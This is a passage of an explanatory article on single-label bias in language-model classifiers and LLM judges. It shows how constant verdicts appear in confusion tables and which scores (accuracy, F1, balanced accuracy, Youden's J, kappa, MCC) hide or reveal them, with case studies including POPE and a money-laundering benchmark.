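# Single-label bias in language models: when a model returns the same verdict for every input, and how to detect it

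## What does it mean for a model to give the same verdict whatever the input?

Single-label bias is a fault in which a language model used to sort or grade things gives the same verdict for all, or nearly all, inputs, although the correct verdicts differ. Suppose a company asks a model to mark 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe, and the model marks all 100 safe. Human reviewers find that 90 are safe and 10 are unsafe. The model agrees with the reviewers 90% of the time, but so would a program that printed "safe" for every reply without reading any of them.

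### How a language model gives a verdict

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far. To use one as a classifier, a developer writes a prompt that holds instructions, a case and a fixed set of labels, such as safe and unsafe, yes and no, or A and B. The prompt may also hold demonstrations, which are example cases with their labels filled in. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, put the usual procedure into one line. For a case x, a context C (the instructions and demonstrations) and a set of labels Y, the verdict is

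the label y in Y with the highest p(y | x, C),

where p(y | x, C) is the probability that the model gives to y as the continuation of the prompt.

The case is often the output of another model. Researchers then call the classifier a judge or a grader, and they call the practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). In the formal definition in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge likewise scores every candidate evaluation of an input and selects the one with the highest score.

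A further step, the readout, turns the model's probabilities or its text into a recorded verdict. *Model Grading*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its evaluation software Inspect, describes a typical readout. The default prompt instructs the grader to reason about an answer and then finish with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect, and a text pattern picks out the last grade in the reply. If the pattern finds no grade, Inspect records the case as unscored and leaves it out of the averages, as the institute's *Scoring Policy* explains. Other evaluators compare the labels' probabilities at the first token of the reply instead of having the judge write the reply out. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this method overstates how much an answer's position in the prompt sways a judge. A faulty readout can also produce a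 constant verdict by itself. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a bug in which the software searched for the word CORRECT, found it inside INCORRECT, and so logged every "incorrect" as "correct".

### Counting the verdicts

The correct label of a case is the one it should receive. In practice, this label comes from careful human reviewers or an answer key. The base rate of a label is the fraction of cases for which it is correct, and the label share is the fraction of the model's verdicts that carry it. In the example, "unsafe" has a base rate of 10% and a label share of zero. A large gap between the two is a warning sign, but a match proves little, since a program that marked ten replies unsafe at random would match perfectly.

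A confusion table has a row for each correct label and a column for each verdict. In the example, the row for safe replies holds 90 and 0, and the row for unsafe replies holds 10 and 0. Class-wise recall is the fraction of cases in a row that the model labels correctly. Here it is 100% for safe replies and 0% for unsafe ones.

When there are only two labels, evaluators usually call the one they are looking for positive. If "unsafe" is positive, the true positive rate is the fraction of unsafe replies that the model marks unsafe, and the true negative rate is the fraction of safe replies that it marks safe. These two rates are the class-wise recalls. Medical statisticians call them sensitivity and specificity, and papers on judges often use the same terms. The false positive rate is the fraction of safe replies that the model marks unsafe, which equals one minus the true negative rate.

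### The constant answerer

The extreme case of single-label bias is a constant answerer, a model or program whose verdict never changes with the input. Write V for the verdict. The verdict is independent of the case when

P(V = y | x) = P(V = y) for every label y and every case x,

that is, when each verdict is equally probable whatever the case contains. A constant answerer satisfies this with one label at probability 1 and the others at 0. A program that tosses a coin for each case satisfies it too, although its verdicts vary. What the coin-tosser shares with the constant answerer is that its verdicts carry no information about the cases. Bayes' rule shows this for the 100 replies. The probability that a reply is unsafe, given that the model marked it safe, is

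P(V = safe | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(V = safe) = 1 × 0.10 / 1 = 0.10.

That is the base rate, which the company could have used before it ran the model at all.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that always gives the same verdict to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They score judges on two properties. Stability is how often the verdict stays the same when only an irrelevant detail of the case changes, and responsiveness is how often the verdict changes when the fact that should decide it changes. A constant judge has perfect stability and zero responsiveness. Much of the testing of judges has measured only stability, such as whether the verdict stays the same when the format or length changes, and a constant judge passes all such tests.

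Real models rarely give the same verdict for every input, and any cut-off for "nearly all" is a convention. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) sets cut-offs for tasks with two equally common labels. It defines collapse as one label taking at least 80% of the verdicts while accuracy is no higher than 60%. "Hard collapse" requires a share of at least 95% and accuracy of 55% or less, in every condition tested for a given model and pair of labels. If the label share is at least 15 points from an even split but accuracy is still 70% or more, the paper calls it drift. These cut-offs depend on the labels being equally common. If one label is correct for only 10% of inputs, a good classifier should give the other label 90% of the time.

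### Patterns that resemble a constant answerer

A model may favour one label and still distinguish between cases. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) answered 50 multiple-choice questions, choosing A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. It was still right 84% of the time, whereas a program that always chose D would have been right about a quarter of the time. *PageRecall* then asked each question again with the options reordered and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose to 92%, while the count of D fell only to 20. The sample is small, but the system could clearly answer the questions despite favouring D.

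*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tests whether a model that prefers some answer slots also ignores what the options say. It showed models the answer options of legal questions without the questions, and placed the correct option in each of the four slots in turn. If a model ignored the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct option in a given slot would equal the rate at which it picks that slot anyway. Those four rates sum to 1 because the model always picks a slot, so the four accuracies would also sum to 1. The measured accuracies summed to 1.427, which shows that the model was using the wording of the options, although it also preferred some slots.

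A model can also return the same label for every input while its probabilities vary. The usual procedure keeps only the most probable label, so a model that gives "safe" a probability of 0.95 for harmless replies and 0.55 for dangerous ones will return "safe" every time, even though its probabilities distinguish the two. Reif and Schwartz note that a slight average lean in probability, such as 55 to 45, can become a drastic one in outcomes if the same label is always the more probable.

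The radiology model in *MIRROR* (2026) scores images for 14 findings, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it never gave a positive verdict for 11 of them. One of the 11 was cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, which was present in 2.7% of cases. Yet the model's AUROC for cardiomegaly was 0.830. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model ranked the images well even though its cardiomegaly verdict was "no" for every patient. *Baszta* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in a Polish text-safety classifier. On texts unlike its training data, the classifier's average probabilities for positive examples in three categories fell about fourfold from roughly 0.8, but its ranking of the texts stayed largely intact. In both systems, a lower threshold would recover much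 of the information missing from the labels, though it would not help a model that gives every input the same score.

Nobody can tell from the labels alone which of the two is at work, and both occur in language models. Guo and Yuan tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words. For each case they computed the logarithm of the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, which is positive when one label is more probable and negative when the other is. In one set of 86 combinations of model and label pair, 45 had collapsed. They then subtracted each combination's average score from all of its scores. This evened out the labels in all 45, but that is weak evidence, because centring almost any set of numbers on its average puts some on each side of zero. Stronger evidence is that accuracy recovered in 36 of them. In those, the models had been distinguishing the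 cases, but a fixed offset in the scores had hidden it. In the other nine, the centred scores carried no information about the case.

People also confuse a judge that returns the same verdict for every input with one that returns the same verdict each time it sees the same input. If an evaluator submits one reply ten times and gets "safe" ten times, the judge is repeatable, as a good judge should be, but the test doesn't show how it would judge a different reply. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points out that a judge that always preferred the answer in position A would get a perfect score for test-retest reliability, which is a judge's agreement with itself on the same items. Two of the judges examined in the paper, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 on that measure while favouring one position by 19 and 12.5 percentage points respectively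 over an even split. A constant preference would be 50 points, so neither judge was constant, but the bias they did have could not be detected from their reliability scores.

Repeatability also depends on temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of tokens. UK AISI advises setting it to zero for reproducible grading, but warns that some disagreement between runs may remain. Repeatability doesn't show whether the verdict depends on the case.

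### When one verdict is the right one

Identical verdicts are evidence of a fault only when the correct labels differ. If all 100 replies in the opening example had been safe, the model would have made no mistake. RewardBench, a public set of 2,981 pairs of answers for testing judges, places the better answer of every pair in position A. In that order, a flawless judge would give the same verdicts as a program that always prints A. Norman and colleagues randomized the position of the better answer in each pair before testing.

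The same problem can arise by chance. If 1% of replies are unsafe, a random batch of 100 contains no unsafe replies about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and "safe" is then the correct verdict for every reply in the batch.

### How a constant judge turns into a finding

An evaluator can mistake a constant judge's output for a result about the systems it judged. A count of no unsafe replies in 100, for example, may suggest that a chatbot is safe even when the judge would have labelled any reply safe. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a judge marks every answer correct, so the model under test gets a reported accuracy of 100% whatever its true accuracy.

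Comparisons between systems suffer as well. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive by how much. If a fraction x of a chatbot's replies is truly unsafe, the judge will on average report the fraction

(true positive rate) × x + (false positive rate) × (1 − x).

When a judge reports the rate of unsafe replies for two chatbots, the difference between the reported rates is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. These last two rates are both 0 for a judge that always answers "safe" and both 1 for a judge that always answers "unsafe", so the factor is zero in both cases. Such a judge reports the same unsafe rate for a chatbot with 2% unsafe replies as for one with 30%.

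Statisticians can often correct for an imperfect judge if they know its true positive and true negative rates. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend divides by the sum of these rates minus one. For a constant judge, the rates sum to exactly one, so the divisor is zero and the correction is undefined. No later analysis can recover differences between inputs from identical verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish both rates beside any corrected score, because the estimates become unstable well before the divisor reaches zero.

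Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that figures of this kind feed directly into decisions about releasing models. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes automatic grading, often by a language model, as increasingly central to how organisations measure AI. This guidance, from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias.

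### Names for the fault

"Single-label bias" is not an established term, and research on the subject uses several others. The broadest is "label bias", which Reif and Schwartz use for a tendency to give certain answers a higher probability regardless of the input. It covers mild preferences as well as constant verdicts. Guo and Yuan's "label collapse" is closer to single-label bias, but they apply it to a model's output labels, so it includes models whose probabilities still change with the input.

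The usual term in work on multiple-choice tests is selection bias. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) divides it into token-level bias, a preference for a letter such as A, and positional bias, a preference for a position in the list, such as the last. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the term positional collapse for an extreme form, in which a model spread its answers over the positions just as it did when it saw no question.

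Researchers who train classifiers tend to use the term "majority-class prediction" when a model always returns the most common label in its training data. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), four of ten training runs ended this way, with accuracy stuck at the base rate of the more common label from the first checkpoint to the last. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) calls the resulting classifiers "single-class predictors" and the event "model collapse", a phrase that elsewhere usually means the decay of models trained on other models' output. The similar-sounding term "single-label classification" refers to the ordinary kind of task in which each case receives exactly one label.

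## What does a constant answer look like in a confusion table, and which scores hide it?

Suppose a test set has 80 safe cases and 20 unsafe ones. Model 1 returns "safe" every time. Model 2 correctly labels 66 of the safe cases and 14 of the unsafe ones. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but their confusion tables are quite different.

Model 1:

| Correct label | Verdict "safe" | Verdict "unsafe" | Total |
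|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Unsafe | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Model 2:

| Correct label | Verdict "safe" | Verdict "unsafe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Unsafe | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

All of Model 1's cases are in the "safe" column, and the "unsafe" column is empty. A model that gives the same verdict for every input always puts all the counts in one column and zeros in the others, whatever the base rates and however many labels there are. A single filled row looks similar but means only that every case in the test had the same correct label. Some software prints verdicts as rows, so it helps to check the axes first.

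### Scores computed within each row

Accuracy pools the rows, so a large row can outweigh a small one. Class-wise recall is computed separately for each row. Model 1 has a recall of 100% on safe cases and 0% on unsafe ones, while Model 2 has 82.5% (66/80) and 70% (14/20). Balanced accuracy, the average of the class recalls, is 0.50 for Model 1 and 0.76 for Model 2. With K labels, a model that always gives the same answer has a recall of 100% on one class and 0% on the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 1/K.

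Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, puts the same information on a different scale when there are two labels:

J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

Youden's J is 0 for Model 1 and 0.53 for Model 2. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two scores always rank classifiers in the same order. A judge's errors also multiply the true difference between two chatbots' unsafe rates by J, so when Model 2 is the judge, a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 5.

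Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, explain J using students who cheat on a yes/no exam. A student who copies a quarter of the answers and guesses the rest has a J of about 0.25, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" or how often the student guesses "yes". By this analogy, Model 2 performs like a student who copied about half the answers, and Model 1 like one who copied none.

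### Scores that allow for chance

Cohen's kappa starts from the observed agreement between verdicts and correct labels, p_o, and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa discounts the agreement expected if both labellers guessed "according to their own label biases" (*Seeing Clearly without Training*, 2026). This expected agreement, p_e, is the sum of each label's base rate multiplied by its label share. For Model 1, p_e is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For Model 2, p_e is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.632, so kappa is 0.168/0.368, or 0.46.

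The correction can be large even for judges that are far from constant. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, which implies a chance agreement (p_e) of about 0.69. Its kappa was well above zero, so it did distinguish between cases, but a reader who saw only "85% agreement" would have overestimated it.

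The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between correct labels and verdicts when both are coded as 0 and 1. Write TP and TN for the counts of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN for the counts of false ones. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

With "unsafe" as the positive label, Model 2's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (14 × 66 − 14 × 6)/√(28 × 20 × 80 × 72) = 840/1,796, or 0.47. Model 1 never answered "unsafe", so TP and FP are both zero and the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, put a tiny number in each empty cell. The coefficient tends to 0 as that number shrinks, and evaluators conventionally record 0.

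A model that is almost constant can do better on this score than it deserves. Chicco and colleagues show that, for base rate b and label share s of the positive label,

Matthews coefficient = J × √[b(1 − b) / (s(1 − s))].

When s is very close to 0 or 1, dividing by the tiny denominator can turn a small J into a much larger Matthews coefficient. In one of their invented examples, 90,000 cases are positive and 11 are negative. The classifier correctly labels one negative case and labels everything else positive. J is 0.09, but the Matthews coefficient is 0.30. If the classifier had labeled that one case positive too, the coefficient would be zero.

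### Why F1 can favour a constant answer

The precision of a label is the fraction of verdicts with that label that are correct. It is calculated from the label's column in the table, whereas recall is calculated from its row. For Model 1, the precision of "safe" is 80/100. The precision of "unsafe" is 0/0, which is undefined, because the model never used that label. A precision of zero would mean that the model used the label and was wrong every time, but software often prints 0 in both cases.

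F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and in counts it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

When calculated from counts, Model 1's F1 for "unsafe" is 0, because the 20 missed cases keep the denominator above zero. This looks like an ordinary score and hides the fact that precision is undefined.

F1 also depends on which label the evaluator calls positive, and it leaves out true negatives. With "unsafe" as the positive label, Model 1 scores 0 and Model 2 scores 0.58. With "safe" as the positive label, Model 1 scores higher even though it gives the same verdict for every input, with 160/180, or 0.89, compared with 132/152, or 0.87, for Model 2.

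The score of a program that always answers "positive" depends only on the base rate p. Its recall is 1, since it misses nothing. Its precision is p, since that is the fraction of all cases that are positive. Therefore

F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p).

A model that labels every input positive gets an F1 of 0.18 when 10% of the inputs are positive, 0.67 when 50% are, and 0.95 when 90% are. A model can therefore score 0.67 on a balanced test without distinguishing between the two classes.

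A constant "positive" also beats random guessing on F1. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how well models classify moral values in text, uses as its baseline a guesser that answers "positive" at the base rate, p. The guesser's precision and recall both equal p, so its F1 does too. In one of the paper's tasks, 19.2% of the cases are positive, so the guesser's F1 is 0.19. A program that always answered "positive" would score 0.32.

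Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about the cases maximises its F1 by labelling everything positive. They also proved that when a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best cut-off for F1 is half the highest F1 it can reach. A classifier with no information gives every case the same probability p, the share of cases that are positive. Its highest F1 is 2p/(1 + p), so the best cut-off is p/(1 + p). Since p is always above this cut-off, every case gets the positive label. A developer who tunes a very weak classifier for F1 can therefore end up with a constant answerer even when following the procedure correctly.

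To get one F1 for several labels, evaluators average the F1 of each label. Macro F1 weights all labels equally, and weighted F1 weights each label by its base rate. Model 1 has a macro F1 of (0.89 + 0)/2 = 0.44 and a weighted F1 of 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.71. Model 2 has a macro F1 of 0.73 and a weighted F1 of 0.81. Model 1's macro F1 shows that something is wrong, but a reader could mistake its weighted F1 for that of a mediocre but working classifier.

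### A constant "yes" in an image test

One model gave the same answer to almost every question in POPE, an early test of how often image-reading models report objects that are not in a picture. The test comes from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) and uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Li, Du and colleagues took 500 images and wrote six questions for each, half about objects in the picture and half about absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the image collection, or from objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture. They called the last setting adversarial.

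These are the results for the adversarial setting, in percent. The recall on "no" questions follows from the accuracy and the recall on "yes" questions, since there are as many "no" questions as "yes" questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall on "yes" | Recall on "no" | F1 | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.00 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 66.67 | 100.00 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.67 | 99.33 | 2.01 | 66.82 | 98.67 |
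| LLaVA | 50.77 | 99.87 | 1.67 | 66.98 | 99.10 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.60 | 83.27 | 49.93 | 71.37 | 66.67 |
| InstructBLIP | 74.37 | 93.33 | 55.41 | 78.45 | 68.97 |

MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to all 3,000 questions, and its F1 is exactly that of a program that always answers "yes", which is 2p/(1 + p), or 2/3 when the base rate p is one half. It did the same when the absent objects were common ones. When they were chosen at random, its accuracy was 50.03%, which corresponds to one correct "no" in 3,000 answers.

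Li and colleagues chose F1 as their main score. By that measure MultiModal-GPT is less than five points behind MiniGPT-4, although MiniGPT-4 could tell present objects from absent ones at least some of the time and MultiModal-GPT could not. Accuracy separates them by almost 17 points. To their credit, the researchers also printed the share of "yes" answers and pointed out that three of the five models said "yes" nearly always. (POPE's software looks for the words "yes" and "no" in a reply, so some of the recorded answers may be wrong.)

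The same floor of 66.67 weakens one argument for the test. Li and colleagues put the question to LLaVA in four different wordings, got F1 scores between 66.67 and 68.65, and took the small spread as a sign that POPE is stable. But a model that answers "yes" almost regardless of the picture will score close to 66.67 under any wording. Their second check is more convincing. They compared the yes/no answers of InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 with the captions those models wrote for the same images. None of the 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP had marked absent appeared in its captions, and for MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did. They ran this check only on the two models whose answers were reasonably mixed, so it doesn't support the scores of the other three.

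All five models are long out of date, but the table is still useful because it lists accuracy, F1 and label share side by side, which is rare.

### A good weighted average with a poor rare class

The opposite imbalance, in which the label that matters most is rare, appears in Saroj, Govindu and colleagues (2026), *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, to sort road crashes into five levels of injury from descriptions built out of police records. On a random test sample of 3,000 crashes the accuracy was 81.4% and the weighted F1 was 81.8%. The results by class were much less even:

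| Severity | Test cases | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No apparent injury | 2,363 | 92.4 |
| Possible injury | 290 | 38.7 |
| Minor injury | 271 | 49.2 |
| Serious injury | 66 | 36.4 |
| Fatal | 10 | 17.4 |

Fatal crashes make up a third of one percent of the sample. An F1 of 100% on that class would have raised the weighted average F1 by only 0.3 points. Macro F1, which gives each of the five classes equal weight, was 46.8%.

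The model does not give the same answer for every crash. A program that always returned "no apparent injury" would have a weighted F1 of about 69% and a macro F1 of about 18%, and the model scores clearly higher on both. But the program's accuracy would be 78.8%, within three points of the trained model's. Anyone who reports accuracy on lopsided data should also report this baseline.

Saroj and colleagues stress that the 17.4% figure is very uncertain because there were only ten fatal cases. They also trained a second version on equal numbers of crashes from each class and tested it on 493 of each. Its F1 for fatal crashes was 65.9%, but its weighted F1 was only 57.7%. The two test sets differ too much for a direct comparison, but the second version would look worse to someone who read only the weighted F1.

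### Telling a constant answerer from a coin

A program that guesses at random can have the same balanced accuracy, 0.50, as one that always gives the same answer. If a program ignores the case and answers "unsafe" with probability q, its true positive rate averages q and its true negative rate averages 1 − q. Its average J is therefore q + (1 − q) − 1 = 0, and its balanced accuracy averages 0.50, for any q. A fair coin has q = 0.5, and the two constant answerers have q = 0 and q = 1. Kappa and the Matthews coefficient also average zero for all of these programs.

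Label share separates them at once. When there are many labels, entropy condenses the shares into one number:

H = −Σ s_k log₂ s_k,

where s_k is the share of label k and a label that never occurs adds nothing. H is 0 bits when one label takes every verdict, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ K bits when the model uses all K labels equally often. This table compares the two models with a fair coin, using the coin's average result on the same 100 cases (40 of the safe cases and 10 of the unsafe ones right).

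| Score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 (by convention) | 0.47 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Share of "safe" | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of verdicts (bits) | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |

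Entropy measures how the verdicts are spread, not whether they are correct. The correct labels have an entropy of 0.72 bits, but so do random verdicts that are "safe" 80% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs both entropy and a score such as J, which shows whether the verdicts depend on the cases. If both are zero, the model is giving the same verdict for every case. If J is near zero and the entropy is high, the model is guessing, or its errors have some other cause.

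### Several labels

With more than two labels, a model can neglect one label or several without being constant, and there are measures for how unevenly it treats them. Reif and Schwartz use two. The first, the relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy (RSD), is the spread of the class-wise recalls around the overall accuracy, divided by that accuracy:

RSD = √[(1/K) Σ (acc_k − acc)²] / acc.

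It is 0 when a model does equally well on every class. For a constant answerer on K equally common classes, one recall is 1, the other K − 1 are 0, and the accuracy is 1/K. The average squared deviation is then

(1/K) × [(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K²] = (K − 1)/K².

For a constant answerer, the standard deviation of the per-class recalls is √(K − 1)/K, and dividing it by the accuracy, 1/K, gives an RSD of √(K − 1). This is 1 for two classes, 2 for five and 3 for ten. Guessing with a fair K-sided die gives the same accuracy, but the average recall is 1/K on every class, so the RSD is about 0. RSD can therefore distinguish a constant answerer from a random guesser, but balanced accuracy cannot. The formula √(K − 1) holds only for balanced classes. In the 80/20 example, Model 1 has an RSD of 0.73 and Model 2 has an RSD of 0.09.

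The second measure, BiasScore, works on probabilities. Reif and Schwartz average the probability that the model gives to each label, first within each correct class and then across the classes, so that common classes do not dominate. BiasScore is half the total distance between these averages and an even split:

BiasScore = ½ Σ |average probability of label k − 1/K|.

If a model always puts all its probability on one of K labels, that label's probability is 1 − 1/K away from an even split, and each of the others is 1/K away. These distances add up to 2(1 − 1/K), and half of that is 1 − 1/K. This equals 0.5 when K = 2, which is the maximum for two labels.

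A model that always gives the same answer reaches the maximum BiasScore only if it gives that answer a probability of 1. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for every case has an RSD of 1 on balanced classes but a BiasScore of only 0.05. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, lowered RSD in the Llama-2 models that Reif and Schwartz tested but often raised BiasScore, and they recommend reporting both.

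Lee and colleagues extend their statistical correction for an imperfect judge to any number of labels by estimating the whole confusion table from cases with human labels. The correction inverts this table to get from the judge's verdicts to the true labels. If the judge never uses one of the labels, the table has an empty column and no inverse, so with more than two labels the correction can fail even when the judge isn't constant. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used categories first, which helps if the evaluator doesn't need to distinguish between them.

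### Overuse of a label, or confusion between two labels?

A large count in one cell of a confusion table may mean that the model gives that verdict too often for all inputs, or that it confuses two particular labels. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) use a fixed-margin test to tell these cases apart. They gave language models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, and asked them to name the value each text expressed. The analysis covers the 20 runs with reliable output.

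The test shuffles a model's wrong verdicts among the texts it got wrong. This preserves how many errors the model made on each correct label and how often it used each label wrongly. Ten thousand shuffles show what the table would look like if the model merely had favourite labels. If half of a model's wrong verdicts are "benevolence", then roughly half of its errors on texts about tradition should be "benevolence" too, even without a special link between the two values. A count is evidence of a link only if it is well above the counts in the shuffled tables.

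Ten labels can be confused in 90 ways, counting each direction separately. When the researchers pooled all the models and corrected for multiple tests, 16 of these confusions occurred more often than in the shuffled data, and 8 of the 16 also recurred consistently across models. All eight remained when the researchers kept only the 611 texts on which both human annotators had agreed with the reference label. Models labelled tradition as conformity 4.5 times as often as their general label preferences would predict.

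The direction of the errors also matters. Models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts (concern for all people and for nature) "benevolence" (concern for those close by), but made the reverse mistake on only 2.9%. Chetvergov and colleagues call this a one-way collapse. Stimulation and hedonism, by contrast, were mistaken for each other at similar rates, 18.2% and 14.5%, which suggests a blurred boundary. One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, labelled 80% of the universalism texts "benevolence". It came close to giving a constant answer for that class, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown. These results come from one prompt in one language that named the values without defining them, so other prompts may produce other confusions.

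When a model gives every input the same verdict, the shuffling test finds no excess in any cell of the table, because all the wrong verdicts are identical and shuffling them changes nothing. This is correct, since overuse of one label explains the whole table. The test is uninformative when there are only two labels, because each input then has only one possible wrong verdict.

### Which score should decide between judges?

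Collot and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose judges by balanced accuracy when the judges label one reply at a time to compare how often different chatbots misbehave. They want a score that doesn't change with the base rate in the test set, doesn't depend on which label is called positive, and counts errors on both labels. Accuracy fails the first requirement and F1 fails all three. Macro F1 treats the labels alike but still changes with the base rate. They reject kappa because it also depends on base rates and measures agreement between two fallible labellers, whereas a judge's test set has known answers. Youden's J, a rescaling of balanced accuracy, meets all three requirements. It is also the factor by which a judge scales the true differences between chatbots' rates of misbehaviour.

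One of their examples comes from a real safety test with 1,000 replies, 8.3% of them violations. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless replies, while Judge B finds 57% and clears 92%. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), F1 and macro F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). A judge that never reported a violation would have an accuracy of 0.917, higher than either judge's.

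In a simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking five chatbots 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The exact margins deserve some caution because the simulation drew each judge's true and false positive rates at random between 0 and 1. About half of the judges were therefore worse than guessing, and few evaluators would choose from such a group. The mathematical argument does not depend on the simulation.

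Collot and colleagues caution that a judge with a higher balanced accuracy may still raise more false alarms than an application can tolerate. They also acknowledge assuming that a judge's error rates are the same for every chatbot being compared, which is false if, for example, the judge favours replies from its own model family. With many labels, they add, balanced accuracy gives a rare and poorly annotated class as much influence as a common one. They advise evaluators to inspect the confusion table as well.

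Chicco and colleagues prefer the Matthews coefficient for general use because it is high only when both recalls are high and both kinds of verdict are usually correct. In their example, a classifier correctly labels 90% of 100,000 positive cases and 90% of 10 negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.90, but its Matthews coefficient is only 0.03 because 10,000 of the 10,009 cases it labels negative are positive.

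Balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient can also rank judges differently. In a second example from Collot and colleagues, 20% of 1,000 replies are positive. Judge A finds a quarter of the positives and raises 20 false alarms, while Judge B finds a fifth and raises none. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for A (0.61 against 0.60), but the Matthews coefficient, calculated from the same counts, is higher for B (0.41 against 0.35).

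The better choice depends on how the verdicts are used. Someone who acts on a single verdict, such as by blocking a reply, needs to know how often verdicts with that label are correct, which depends on the base rate. J is more relevant for comparing chatbots. It is also safer for spotting single-label bias. Chicco and colleagues themselves warn that a Matthews coefficient near zero doesn't prove guessing, and that only J and balanced accuracy measure the distance from guessing without distortion. They add that no single score is as informative as the full table. For two labels, an evaluator can report the whole table with four numbers: the number of cases, the base rate and the two recalls.

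## How often does it happen, and which label do models fall back on?

Nobody appears to have measured, across a broad range of tasks, how often language models give the same verdict for every input. The evidence comes from separate studies, most of them designed to measure something else. In these studies, models favour one label much more often than they give it every time, and the favoured label changes with the task, the wording and the model.

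### Money laundering: almost every transaction flagged

In the most extreme recent case, *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can spot money laundering in a network of bank transfers. The data are synthetic, so the correct labels are known. The two test sets contain 3,753 and 2,268 transactions, and a third of the transactions in each are illicit. For each transaction, the prompt described the surrounding accounts and transfers as text. Seven open-weight models from three families, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B, judged every transaction both with and without 12 worked examples in the prompt.

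Without examples, six of the seven models flagged at least 97% of transactions as illicit. They flagged 2.94 to 3.00 times as many transactions as were illicit in the larger set, and 2.91 to 3.00 times as many in the smaller one. Flagging everything would give a ratio of 3. These ratios come from a single run, but the averages over five runs agree with them. On the larger set, the six models caught 97.8% to 100% of the illicit transactions, and about 33% of their flags were correct, which is the base rate. Youden's J works out to no more than about 0.01 for any of them.

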